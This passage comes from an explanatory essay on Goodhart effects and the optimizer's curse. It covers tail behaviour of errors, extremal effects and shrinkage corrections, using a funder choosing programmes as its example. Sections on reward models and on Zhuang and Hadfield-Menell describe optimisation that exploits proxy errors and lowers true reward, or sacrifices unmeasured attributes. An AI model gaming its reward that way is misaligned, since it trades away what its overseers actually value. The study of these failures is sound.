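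Even multiplied errors can limit what selection achieves. Suppose the chance that the error factor exceeds x is 1/x³. The logarithm of the error then has an exponential distribution. With the funder's goal, the average log benefit of the selected programmes levels off at 0.75 as selection becomes stricter, or about 2.1 times the benefit of the typical programme. If a few figures are wrong by several orders of magnitude, even the logarithms of the errors may be heavy-tailed.

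### The heaviest tail among several errors

Most scores contain several errors, and under enough optimisation pressure the one with the heaviest tail dominates, even if it adds little to the variance. Suppose the funder's score has normally distributed noise with an SD of 0.57 in logarithms, plus a second error with an SD of 0.1 and a power-law tail (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). The second error raises the noise variance by only 3 percent. A large error below about 2.4 is more likely to come from the normal noise, but for errors above 3, the second error is about 90 times as likely to be the source.

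An error of 2.4 in the natural logarithm of the score multiplies the score by 11, and each source produces an error that large in only about 1 in 65,000 programmes. The second error is therefore irrelevant to a choice among 20 programmes, though it would matter in a computer search through a million candidates.

### How to check the tails

The chooser should examine the errors directly where possible, because a heavy-tailed score may only reflect a few options that really are outstanding. A light-tailed score is more reassuring, since a heavy-tailed error would normally make the score heavy-tailed too, although a heavy-tailed goal could in principle offset the error. For random errors, the chooser can use the differences between repeated measurements.

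A quantile plot is the easiest check. The chooser sorts the errors and plots them against the values expected from a normal or exponential distribution. If the distribution fits, the points lie close to a straight line. On an exponential plot, the points curve upwards if the upper tail is heavier than exponential and downwards if it is lighter.

The Hill estimator measures how heavy a power-law tail is. It divides each of the k largest errors by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If k is 4 and the five largest errors are 12, 8, 6, 5 and 4, the ratios are 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25, and their logarithms average 0.60. This implies that the chance of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x^1.65. The standard error of a Hill estimate is about the estimate divided by √k, or 0.30 here, so an estimate from four values is very imprecise. Analysts usually repeat the calculation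 for many values of k. A stable result over a range of k suggests a power law.

No method can reveal much about errors too rare to appear in the sample. If 1 score in 100 has a gross error, a check of 100 scores has a 37 percent chance of finding none. After m checks without a gross error, the funder can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/m. Even a low rate matters, because a single gross error among the candidates can determine which one is selected. To be equally confident that a pool of 20 candidates has less than a 5 percent chance of containing one, the funder would need about 1,200 clean checks. Most funders can't do that many, and would do better to check the top few programmes individually for gross errors.

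### Measurements of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 random strings, and used the larger one to score 16,000 outputs from a language model. Scores were roughly normal for the smaller reward model on random strings and for the larger one on the language model's outputs. The larger reward model's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

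They also searched for strings with extreme rewards, since random sampling rarely finds any. The best string scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3, and the language model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using that string 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, a very small gain for a divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it did not rule out heavy tails.

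If reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, the theorems imply that optimisation should keep helping. But in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, optimisation eventually lowered the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors depend on the goal. They also say that a stronger search might find heavy tails, or that the models in those experiments might have differed from the ones they examined. A chooser who finds light tails therefore still has to check whether the errors depend on the goal.

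Later measurements support the concern about dependence. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) applied six reward models to mathematics and programming problems, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. Best-of-n selection succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. If both sets of scores are normal and the wrong answers have the larger SD, the highest-scoring answer will eventually be a wrong one as n grows, even though neither tail is heavy.

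Yano and colleagues estimate that this happens when the number of candidates reaches roughly

exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the average and SD of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the averages differ by 1 and the correct answers have an SD of 1, the estimate is about 3,000 candidates when the wrong answers have an SD of 1.25, but only 260 when it is 1.3. Small errors in the measured SDs therefore change the answer greatly. Their tests of fit also say little about whether real tails are heavy, because the family of distributions they fitted includes both light-tailed and heavy-tailed members.

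When the correct answers are unknown, they fit two normal distributions to the scores and assume the one with the higher average represents correct answers. This assumption fails if the reward model scores wrong answers higher, which is when the chooser most needs a warning. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead checks how true value changes with score rank near the top, using answers of known quality. This takes more work but can detect dependence that the scores alone would not show.

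Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, calculated a Hill estimate for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found that the estimates differed widely. A single check of a reward model may therefore miss the prompts where selection is most risky. They warn that estimates from fewer than 50 responses are unreliable. Their rewards have a fixed maximum, and by a heavy tail they mean that many responses score close to it, so their results do not show whether reward models make the rare, very large errors that the heavy-tailed theorem describes.

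## Checking whether selection leaves the range where the score was tested

The error in a score can depend on the goal because the formula works for ordinary options but not extreme ones. For example, height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. People usually test a score on ordinary options and then use it to search for exceptional ones, so selection can leave the tested range. This is the extremal Goodhart effect, and it can happen even if every input is exact.

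### Two ways a tested formula can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two simple models of the effect. In what they call model insufficiency, a single relation between inputs and goal holds everywhere, but the chooser uses a simplified version that is accurate only near the options already observed. For example, an analyst may fit a straight line because the curvature is too slight to notice in the data. Selection then moves towards options where the curvature matters.

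In a change of regime, the relation between the score and the goal changes beyond some point. In one model, the goal equals the score plus one constant up to a threshold, and the score plus a different constant above it. Suppose the goal equals the score up to 10 and the score minus 5 above that. An option that scores 11 is then worth only 6, and the score must exceed 15 before the goal is higher than it was at 10. Wind speed is a physical example, because it varies with height differently inside the atmospheric boundary layer (the air nearest the ground) than above it. Measurements from below the threshold give no information about the constant that applies above it.

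Model insufficiency causes errors even inside the tested range, but they can be very small. Suppose an athlete who trains x hours a week improves by x − x²/20. A coach fits a straight line to data from athletes whose weekly training hours are evenly spread between 0 and 4. The line, 0.13 + 0.8x, explains 99.6 percent of the variance and is never wrong by more than 0.13 within that range.

| Hours a week | Improvement predicted by the line | True improvement |
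|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 12.9 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 16.1 | 0 |
| 30 | 24.1 | −15.0 |

Leaving the tested range can help. The best amount of training, 10 hours, is far outside the data, and an athlete who trains for 4 hours would gain by moving to any amount between 4 and 16. But the line keeps rising as hours increase, so a coach who follows it will recommend 30 hours if the athlete has the time.

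### What more data can fix

Suppose each measured improvement also contains random noise with an SD of 0.5. The standard error of the line's prediction for 30 hours is 1.2 with data from 100 people and 0.12 with data from 10,000. Even with more data, the prediction settles at 24.1, which is 39 too high.

More data from the same range help only if the coach uses them to test the shape of the relation. With 100 people, a standard significance test has about a 22 percent chance of detecting the curvature, and raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 550 people. A single person who trains 10 hours a week would improve by about 3 less than the line predicts. That gap is six times the SD of the noise, so one observation outside the range can be more informative than hundreds inside it.

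A more flexible model can change its shape as data arrive. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher true rewards and less overoptimisation. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. However, a more flexible model can also fit noise more easily.

### How noise draws a search to the extremes

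Suppose the coach knows that the relation is quadratic and fits a quadratic curve to the data from the 100 people. The formula has the correct form, so any remaining error comes from fitting it to a limited number of noisy measurements. The curve's prediction has a standard error of 0.08 at 2 hours, where data are plentiful, but 2.7 at 10 hours and 33 at 30 hours.

If the coach searches from 0 to 30 hours for the highest point on the fitted curve, the search picks 30 hours in about 20 percent of samples. In those samples, the curve predicts an average improvement of about 31, but the actual result is −15. Over all samples, the recommended amounts produce an average improvement of about zero, compared with 3.2 for staying at 4 hours. Because the search picks the highest estimate, it tends to pick amounts whose estimates are much too high, and such errors are most common where data are sparse.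 With 10,000 people, the recommendation is usually within an hour of the best amount.

Noise in an input can have the opposite effect. Suppose the coach goes back to the straight line and uses it to choose among 1,000 existing training plans, whose hours are normally distributed with a mean of 8 and an SD of 3. Since the line always rises, the coach picks the plan with the most hours. If the hours are exact, the chosen plan has 17.7 hours on average and produces an average improvement of 2.0. If the hours are self-reported with an error SD of 3, the chosen plan's true hours average 14.9 and the average improvement is 3.6. The noise helps here because it makes the coach less likely to pick the most extreme plans. More accurate measurement can therefore lead to worse choices when the formula is wrong, although in this example a plan picked at random would do better than either, with an average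 improvement of 4.4.

### Why an imperfect score is not enough

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues in *Constructing Goodhart* that an imperfect correlation between score and goal is not enough to make optimisation harmful. If the score is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, optimising it harder still improves the goal on average. The tail theorems similarly show that independent errors can remove the benefit of selection but cannot make it worse than a random choice.

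Wentworth looks for the missing assumption in an old story about Soviet factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, so they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. The number is a good guide to how many machines to run, because extra machines affect the value only by producing more nails. But it is a bad guide to which mould to use, because a smaller mould produces more nails by making each one smaller.

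Even then, the smaller mould does no harm if the factory has been making nails that are uselessly large. Wentworth expects harm in practice because most organisations have already made the improvements that have no drawback, which leaves them at a Pareto optimum, where improving one measure makes another worse. The factory may still gain at first if it has been making too few nails, but if it keeps increasing the number, it will eventually pass the best balance between number and size.

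The discussion below the post contains a simpler example. Someone wants to maximise x + y, with x² + y² at most 2, but can measure only x. Inside this circle, raising x while holding y constant always increases the total. At the edge, raising x further means lowering y. The largest possible x is √2, where y is zero and the total is about 1.41. The highest possible total is 2, where x and y are both 1.

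Whether pursuing x does harm depends on the starting point. If the options are scattered evenly over the circle, y averages zero at every level of x, so stricter selection for x keeps raising the average total. But someone who starts at the best point and pursues x loses 0.59.

### Features missing from the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model of such trade-offs. The state of the world has several attributes, each with a lowest possible value, and a person wants more of all of them. A cost function that rises with every attribute limits which states are feasible. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase it. Nothing in the model is uncertain, so all the error is specification error.

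They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest value. Suppose one of them were still higher. The machine could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose a proxy that contains only revenue and quality. In the simulation, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

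Suppose, for example, that revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero. The total starts at 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. If the system continues to the proxy's maximum, revenue and quality reach 7.1, the other two fall to zero, and the total falls to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point using an attribute's sensitivity, the utility it adds per unit of extra cost. In this example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so moving resources to revenue raises utility. The sensitivities are equal when both attributes are at 5. Beyond that point, the system takes resources from diversity, where they would add more utility.

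Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimising any such proxy eventually lowers utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the states that reach it and that the cost function allows form a compact set, one that is bounded and includes its edges. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that the cost function rules out or whose utility is below the given level. If costs and utilities add up across attributes, it is enough that each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and that its marginal cost never becomes negligible.

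They also prove that two remedies work under further assumptions. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. Otherwise, the person can keep replacing the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that are currently most sensitive. Each new proxy is reliable near the state the person chose it for, as long as the machine does not waste resources. If the machine might waste them, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once, because it might sacrifice a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy.

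The model describes a process that can trade any attribute the score omits for one it includes. A funder choosing from a fixed list of 20 programmes cannot make such trades. The model becomes relevant if the funder redesigns its programmes every year to raise their scores. For example, if the formula ignores how long benefits last, the funder could raise scores by cutting the follow-up visits that make benefits last.

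### When the omission leaves people worse off

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts these theorems but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when a proxy fails. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, both at least zero. True utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0 from any starting point.

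Compactness is too weak to guarantee harm because it holds in this example even when the proxy does none. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 in a world that starts with 3 units of each feature, but rises from 4 to 4.25 in one that starts with 2 units of each. The theorem guarantees harm only if beauty can fall far enough. If the minimum for beauty were −0.3 instead of zero, the final utility would be 3.96 and both worlds would end up worse off.

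The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If utility cannot fall below some level, every affordable state reaches that level. The definition ignores the attributes' own minimums, so the set of these states extends downwards without end and is not compact. But applying an S-shaped function to x + y keeps utility between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. Optimising the proxy then has the same outcome and harms the same worlds, although compactness no longer holds.

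Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every feasible state with the highest true utility. Fully maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their minimums, so it cannot reach any of those states. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are now.

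Actual Balance distinguishes the two worlds in the example. When beauty is zero, utility is at most 4.25, which is worse than a present utility of 6 but better than one of 4. The condition depends only on how states rank from worse to better, so it can be checked without an exact scale of utility.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the theorem on omitted attributes already shows where the process ends. But people can judge it without writing down the whole goal. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications can ask whether it would be worse off than today if its papers had no significance, however many it published. If so, pursuing the count without limit will eventually do harm.

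Neth also distinguishes the loss relative to the best feasible state from the loss relative to the present. In his example, the best state has a utility of 6.64, and maximising the proxy gives 2.40 less. Finding and maximising the true utility is worthwhile if the effort reduces utility by less than this. Compared with the present, maximising the proxy lowers utility by 1.75 if the world starts at 6 and raises it by 0.25 if the world starts at 4.

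Neth concludes that the metrics used in cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) are proxies that will often fail in the long run. He acknowledges that the model does not predict how soon this happens. In many real choices, the process stops long before its final state, so the theorem alone is not a reason to reject such metrics.

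### One effect or two

Researchers disagree about whether regressional and extremal effects are different things. The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional effect is not a Goodhart effect at all. If average ability keeps rising with height, choosing players by height gives imperfect results, but height is no worse a guide among the tallest players than among the rest. The post would reserve the term for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant instead call the regressional effect the most fundamental of their four kinds, because no inexact measure can avoid it.

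Other work uses a single error term. Maier and colleagues describe how, under stronger optimisation, the selected cases are increasingly those with a large discrepancy between score and goal, and the goal becomes small by comparison. Majka and El-Mhamdi vary the tail of a single discrepancy and its dependence on the goal, and find outcomes from benign to severe. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats its heavy-tailed case as regressional, even though extreme selection in that case loses everything that moderate selection gained.

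In the coach's example, the discrepancy between the line and the goal is (x² − 4x + 2.67)/20, which is small inside the tested range and large outside it. Noise adds to this discrepancy, and the mathematics can treat the sum as a single error term. The effect of selection on a given set of scores depends only on the joint distribution of the goal and this total error.

The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. Suppose the average value of the goal declines among the highest scores. If heavy-tailed noise is the cause, repeated measurements can reveal and reduce it. If the formula is wrong at the extremes, remeasuring the inputs does not correct it and may make the choice worse, as with the 1,000 training plans. The experiments by Gao and colleagues also support the distinction, because independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline in true reward they observed.

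The labels are therefore most helpful when they refer to causes. Either the inputs or the formula can produce a decline at high scores, so a chooser who sees a decline still has to find out which of them caused it.

### Distance from the tested options

The simplest warning sign is that the leading options differ from those used to test the score. The chooser can compare each input with its tested range, but should also check combinations of inputs. Suppose larger programmes nearly always cost more, with a correlation of 0.9 between the logarithms of reach and cost. A programme with a reach 1.5 SDs above average and a cost 1.5 SDs below is within the usual range on both inputs, but allowing for the correlation, it is 6.7 SDs from the average programme. A score that divides reach by cost will tend to favour such programmes.

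*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a formula that connects distance with the true result. Let r be the correlation between score and goal among the original options. Let χ², the chi-squared distance, be the average squared proportional change that selection makes to the options' probabilities. If both gains are in SDs of the original options, then

gain in goal ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

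The score is the sum of a part that follows the goal and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Selection can raise the average score through the remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any larger gain must come partly from the part that follows the goal. This bound holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, provided selection only picks options that could have appeared in the original population.

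For best-of-n selection, the distance is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table assumes normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.8.

| Candidates | χ² distance | Guaranteed gain in the goal | Gain if goal and error are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 49 | none | 2.01 |

The guarantee disappears long before the gain would in the normal model. The funder's score has a correlation of 0.61 with the goal, and at that correlation the guarantee is gone by eight candidates. The correlation alone therefore cannot rule out harm from choosing among 20 programmes, though the choice may still be harmless. To judge that, the funder has to rely on what it knows about the errors.

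A large distance also does not show that the score is failing. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the model step by step, moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. They point out that some changes add distance without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. Distance is therefore most useful for comparing runs of the same method at different strengths.

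### Disagreement among models

A chooser can also fit several models and check where their predictions differ. The coach's straight line and the true curve differ by at most 0.13 inside the tested range, but by 3 at 10 hours and 39 at 30 hours. A coach who did not know which was right would at least know not to trust either at 30 hours without a test.

The models must be able to make different mistakes. If the coach splits 10,000 people into two groups and fits a straight line to each, the two predictions for 30 hours will typically differ by only about 0.2, although both are wrong by 39. Comparing models of the same form fitted to different samples reveals noise but not an error in the formula they share. Neth similarly points out that several proxies used at once may all leave out a feature that nobody can measure.

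### Spot checks of the goal

The most direct evidence comes from measuring the goal itself, or something closer to it, for a few high-scoring options. The chooser should compare the result with the value expected at that score, not with the raw score, because ordinary noise already makes high scores too high. In the normal model of the running example, programmes that score 1.5 above average are expected to be about 0.56 better than average. If their measured average is near 0.56, that would suggest the relation found among ordinary programmes still holds, while an average near zero would suggest it no longer holds.

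The funder can distinguish these two results with a few checks if the checks are accurate. The true values of programmes with the same score have an SD of about 0.40, so measuring four of these programmes exactly gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each measurement has an error SD of 0.5, the funder needs to measure about ten programmes for the same chance. These measurements must be separate from the ones that produced the scores.

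The chooser should watch whether the average goal has stopped rising or begun to fall, because other apparent warning signs can appear while selection is still helping. The gap between the predicted and the true reward, which Gao and colleagues treat as a measure of how far optimisation has exploited the reward model, also grows with the number of candidates in the normal model, where selection always helps. The correlation between score and goal among the top options can fall to zero while the average goal keeps rising, as in the benign case of Majka and El-Mhamdi.

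Neth suggests "chill optimization", a rule based on such checks: pursue the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better one. This requires much less information than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, which assume that someone can measure every feature and its sensitivity. Neth argues that if that were possible, there would be little reason to use a proxy.

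The rule can still fail if the harm appears late or has another cause. A funder that cuts follow-up visits may see good results for a year before the benefits fade. A drought in the same year could make a good programme look worse, so the funder would also need to know how similar communities fared without the programme.

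## Correcting the scores before choosing

Even if the errors are light-tailed and the score still works among the leading options, the highest score is too high on average. Shrinkage corrects this by moving each score towards an average, with noisier scores moving further. This can change which option comes first.

### Combining a prior with a score

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which Luke Muehlhauser recommends in the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. It has four steps:

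1. State a prior, the distribution of true values that the chooser expects before seeing any scores.
2. State how noisy each score is.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate each option's posterior mean, its average true value given the scores.
4. Choose the option with the highest posterior mean.

Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and a score S has normal noise with variance s². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each possible true value g by the density of the score given g:

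posterior ∝ exp(−(g − m)²/(2τ²)) × exp(−(S − g)²/(2s²)).

The exponent is quadratic in g, so the posterior is also normal and its mean lies at its peak. At the peak, (g − m)/τ² = (S − g)/s², which gives

posterior mean = m + r(S − m), with r = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here r is the reliability of the score. The posterior variance is rs².

Suppose programmes' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25, and noise is the only error. A tutoring programme scores higher than a vaccination programme, but the tutoring estimate comes from a small trial, while the vaccination estimate is based on much better data.

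| Programme | Score | Noise variance | Reliability | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Vaccination | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The vaccination programme is now the better choice, although the chance that it really is better is only about 63 percent. The tutoring programme would need a score of 1.74 to tie with it.

The beer-rating website BeerAdvocate uses the same kind of correction. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes it in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The site treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the overall average, which was then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews is therefore rated 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 is rated 4.70.

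Karnofsky found no formal justification for the number ten. In the normal model, the right number is the variance among reviews of the same beer divided by the variance in true quality among beers. Ten is right if the standard deviation among reviews of the same beer is about three times the standard deviation in true quality among beers.

### Why the correction works

Let Ĝᵢ be the posterior mean of option i's true value given all the scores, and let k be the option with the highest posterior mean. The scores alone determine k, so option k's expected true value given those scores is Ĝₖ. The expected overstatement is therefore zero for every set of scores, and so zero overall.

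Any other rule that uses the same scores picks some option j, whose expected true value Ĝⱼ is at most Ĝₖ. Choosing by the posterior mean therefore cannot lower the expected value of the choice.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives both proofs and raises a puzzle about them. With a very wide prior, the posterior means are almost equal to the raw scores, so the same estimates seem to be both biased and unbiased. But the proofs assume that the true values follow the prior. If the true values varied that widely, noise would rarely change their order and the top score would be barely too high.

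If the prior is wrong, the overstatement can return. In the running example, the total error variance is 0.42, so the correct factor is 0.37, which reduces the winner's average score of 1.53 to its expected true value of 0.57. A funder who assumed a prior variance of 1 instead of 0.25 would use a factor of 0.70 and expect 1.08, which is 0.51 too high. A funder who assumed 0.1 would expect 0.29, which is 0.28 too low. Neither mistake changes the choice among the 20 programmes, but either could change a comparison with a programme outside the list.

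### Where the prior comes from

The best source for estimating the shrinkage factor is a record of past programmes that contains both their original scores and later measurements of the goal. The funder can fit a straight line that predicts the measured goal from the score, and use its slope as the estimate. This estimate allows for specification error as well as noise.

The record may include only programmes that the funder chose for their high scores. This does not bias the slope if the relation is linear and the choice depended only on the score, but a narrow range of scores makes the slope less precise.

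Without such a record, the funder can use empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the scores themselves. When the noise is independent of F, the formula's value at exact inputs, the variance of the scores is the variance of F plus the variance of the noise. If the 20 scores have a variance of 0.67 and repeated measurements show a noise variance of 0.33, the difference, 0.34, estimates the variance of F. The shrinkage factor is then 0.34/0.67, or about 0.51.

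With only 20 scores, this factor is imprecise. The variance of the scores has a standard error of about 0.22, and a change of one standard error either way moves the factor to 0.27 or 0.63. Smith and Winkler also suggested a hierarchical prior, which treats the prior's own mean as uncertain and shrinks the scores towards a weighted average of the mean the chooser expected and the mean of the actual scores.

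### Pooling unrelated quantities

A theorem from the 1950s supports shrinkage even if the chooser has no reason to think the true values are similar. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, explains the theorem and examines its implications.

Suppose someone has one normal measurement of each of k quantities, all with the same known noise variance s². Taking every measurement at face value seems the obvious choice. But Charles Stein proved that, with three or more quantities, another method has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true values are. James and Stein later gave a formula for such a method, which multiplies every measurement by

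1 − (k − 2)s²/ΣSᵢ².

With four or more quantities, one can also shrink the measurements towards their average. For the 20 programmes, this would reduce the expected squared error in the estimates of F from 0.33 to about 0.19 per programme. Knowing the prior exactly would reduce it to 0.17, so estimating the prior from the scores adds only about 0.02 to the error.

Efron and Morris tried this on 18 baseball players, using each player's success rate in his first 45 times at bat. Rates shrunk towards the players' average of 0.265 predicted their later results better than the raw rates did. Roberto Clemente's rate of 0.400 was far above this average, but luck alone gives a rate based on 45 attempts a standard deviation of about 0.07.

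The theorem holds even when the quantities are unrelated. Efron and Morris added the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 success rates. If 40 percent of a sample of cars are foreign, shrinkage moves that estimate down towards the combined average of about 27 percent. But someone who recorded the same sample as 60 percent domestic would also move that figure down, and the two estimates would contradict each other by adding up to less than 100 percent. It also seems absurd for baseball results to affect an estimate about cars.

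Vassend and colleagues reply that the theorem concerns total accuracy and does not guarantee a better estimate of each quantity. In the tutoring and vaccination example, if the funder shrinks a score with a noise variance of 0.33 by the factor 0.43, accuracy improves on average for the roughly 93 percent of programmes whose true value is within 0.91 of the mean. For an outstanding programme with a true value of 1.5, shrinking raises the expected squared error from 0.33 to 0.79.

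Vassend and colleagues recommend pooling when background knowledge suggests that the true values are close, as with average heights in northern European countries. They know of no general rule for how close the values must be. They also argue that a Bayesian who considers two quantities unrelated cannot let evidence about one change the estimate of the other, even to improve total accuracy.

Similar programmes provide evidence about one another, which is a better reason to pool their scores than the theorem. For example, a funder can use the scores of 19 tutoring programmes to estimate how good such programmes usually are and how much they vary, which helps in interpreting the score of a twentieth. The theorem alone is not a good reason to pool unlike programmes, because it concerns total accuracy, and a funder who chooses one programme has little use for that.

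### Correcting the winner without a prior

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) corrects the winner's score without assuming a prior. An option wins only if its score exceeds the runner-up's, so the paper's conditional method treats the winning score as a draw from a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value that would make the observed score the median of this distribution. It is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true values are.

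The table applies this method to a winning score of 1.53 with a noise SD of 0.57. The method corrects only for noise, so the estimates are of F.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 1.45 | −1.26 |

The correction is almost zero for a clear winner but can be extreme for a narrow one. If the winner's true value were far below the runner-up's score, most of its wins would be narrow, so a narrow win is consistent with a very low true value.

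Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method. It first calculates a range for each option, such that all the ranges together have a 99.5 percent probability of containing their options' true values. It then applies the conditional correction within the winner's range. With 20 equally noisy programmes, the estimate in the last row could not fall below about −0.57. The chance of an overestimate stays between 49.75 and 50.25 percent.

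They applied both methods to JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. At a centre in San Jose, the programme raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. Researchers later tried to copy it at 12 other sites and found an average loss of $1,135 (standard error $1,315). In simulations based on the original trial, the best site's estimate was too high nearly 90 percent of the time, typically by almost $2,000.

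The corrections changed the actual San Jose estimate by no more than $3, because that site was so far ahead of the others. Andrews and colleagues therefore conclude that the replication was disappointing because the programme's effects differed between the two studies, not because of selection. They had to reconstruct the original standard errors, but these would have to be at least 72 percent larger to change the conclusion.

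The correction mattered more when they selected neighbourhoods for families with housing vouchers in the 50 largest American commuting areas. They compared the adult income rank of children from poorer families in the selected neighbourhoods with that in the average neighbourhood where voucher families lived.

| Method | Average estimated gain, percentile points | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
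| Uncorrected | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

Andrews and colleagues also tested empirical Bayes with a normal prior on simulated neighbourhoods. The method reduced but did not remove the overstatement, because the normal distribution fitted the true effects poorly. Its intervals contained the true value only 1 percent of the time in some areas and more than 80 percent in others.

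Their own methods do not depend on a prior, but they only estimate how good the winner is. Unlike the Bayesian correction, they cannot be used to decide whether to prefer an option with a lower but more reliable score. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to whole league tables, where low-ranked options look worse than they are.

### Shrinking large effects less

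A normal prior may shrink truly exceptional options too much. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a correction for online experiments at Meta that shrinks large effects less. If S is the estimated effect and the prior mean is zero, they replace the prior variance τ² in the shrinkage formula with

(S² + τ²)/4.

An estimate more than about 1.7 prior SDs from zero is then shrunk less than usual, and one closer to zero is shrunk more. For very large estimates, the correction almost disappears.

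Mudd and colleagues tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the repeated result by 12 percent compared with the raw estimate, and the new method reduced it by 21 percent. The repeated experiments measured the same business outcomes, so they tested how well each method handles noise, not whether those outcomes were the right goal.

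The method would also reverse the choice between the tutoring and vaccination programmes, giving tutoring 0.88 and vaccination 0.76, because it treats the high tutoring score as a sign that the true effect may be large. This is reasonable if true effects have heavy tails, as they may at Meta. But the size of the correction depends on the same noisy estimate, so the method also corrects lucky results less. In simulations where the normal prior was correct, ordinary shrinkage was more accurate.

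### How much to discount charity estimates

Karnofsky objects to choosing charities by explicit estimates of expected value without accounting for how reliable those estimates are. He imagines someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that the same money would save two lives through medical research. Ranking the options by their raw estimates favours the research.

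His most striking calculation uses a normal prior with mean 0 and SD 1 and an estimate of X whose error also has an SD of X. The posterior mean is

X/(X² + 1).

This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, 0.10 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100. Above 1, larger claims therefore deserve less weight. Karnofsky uses this result to answer "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

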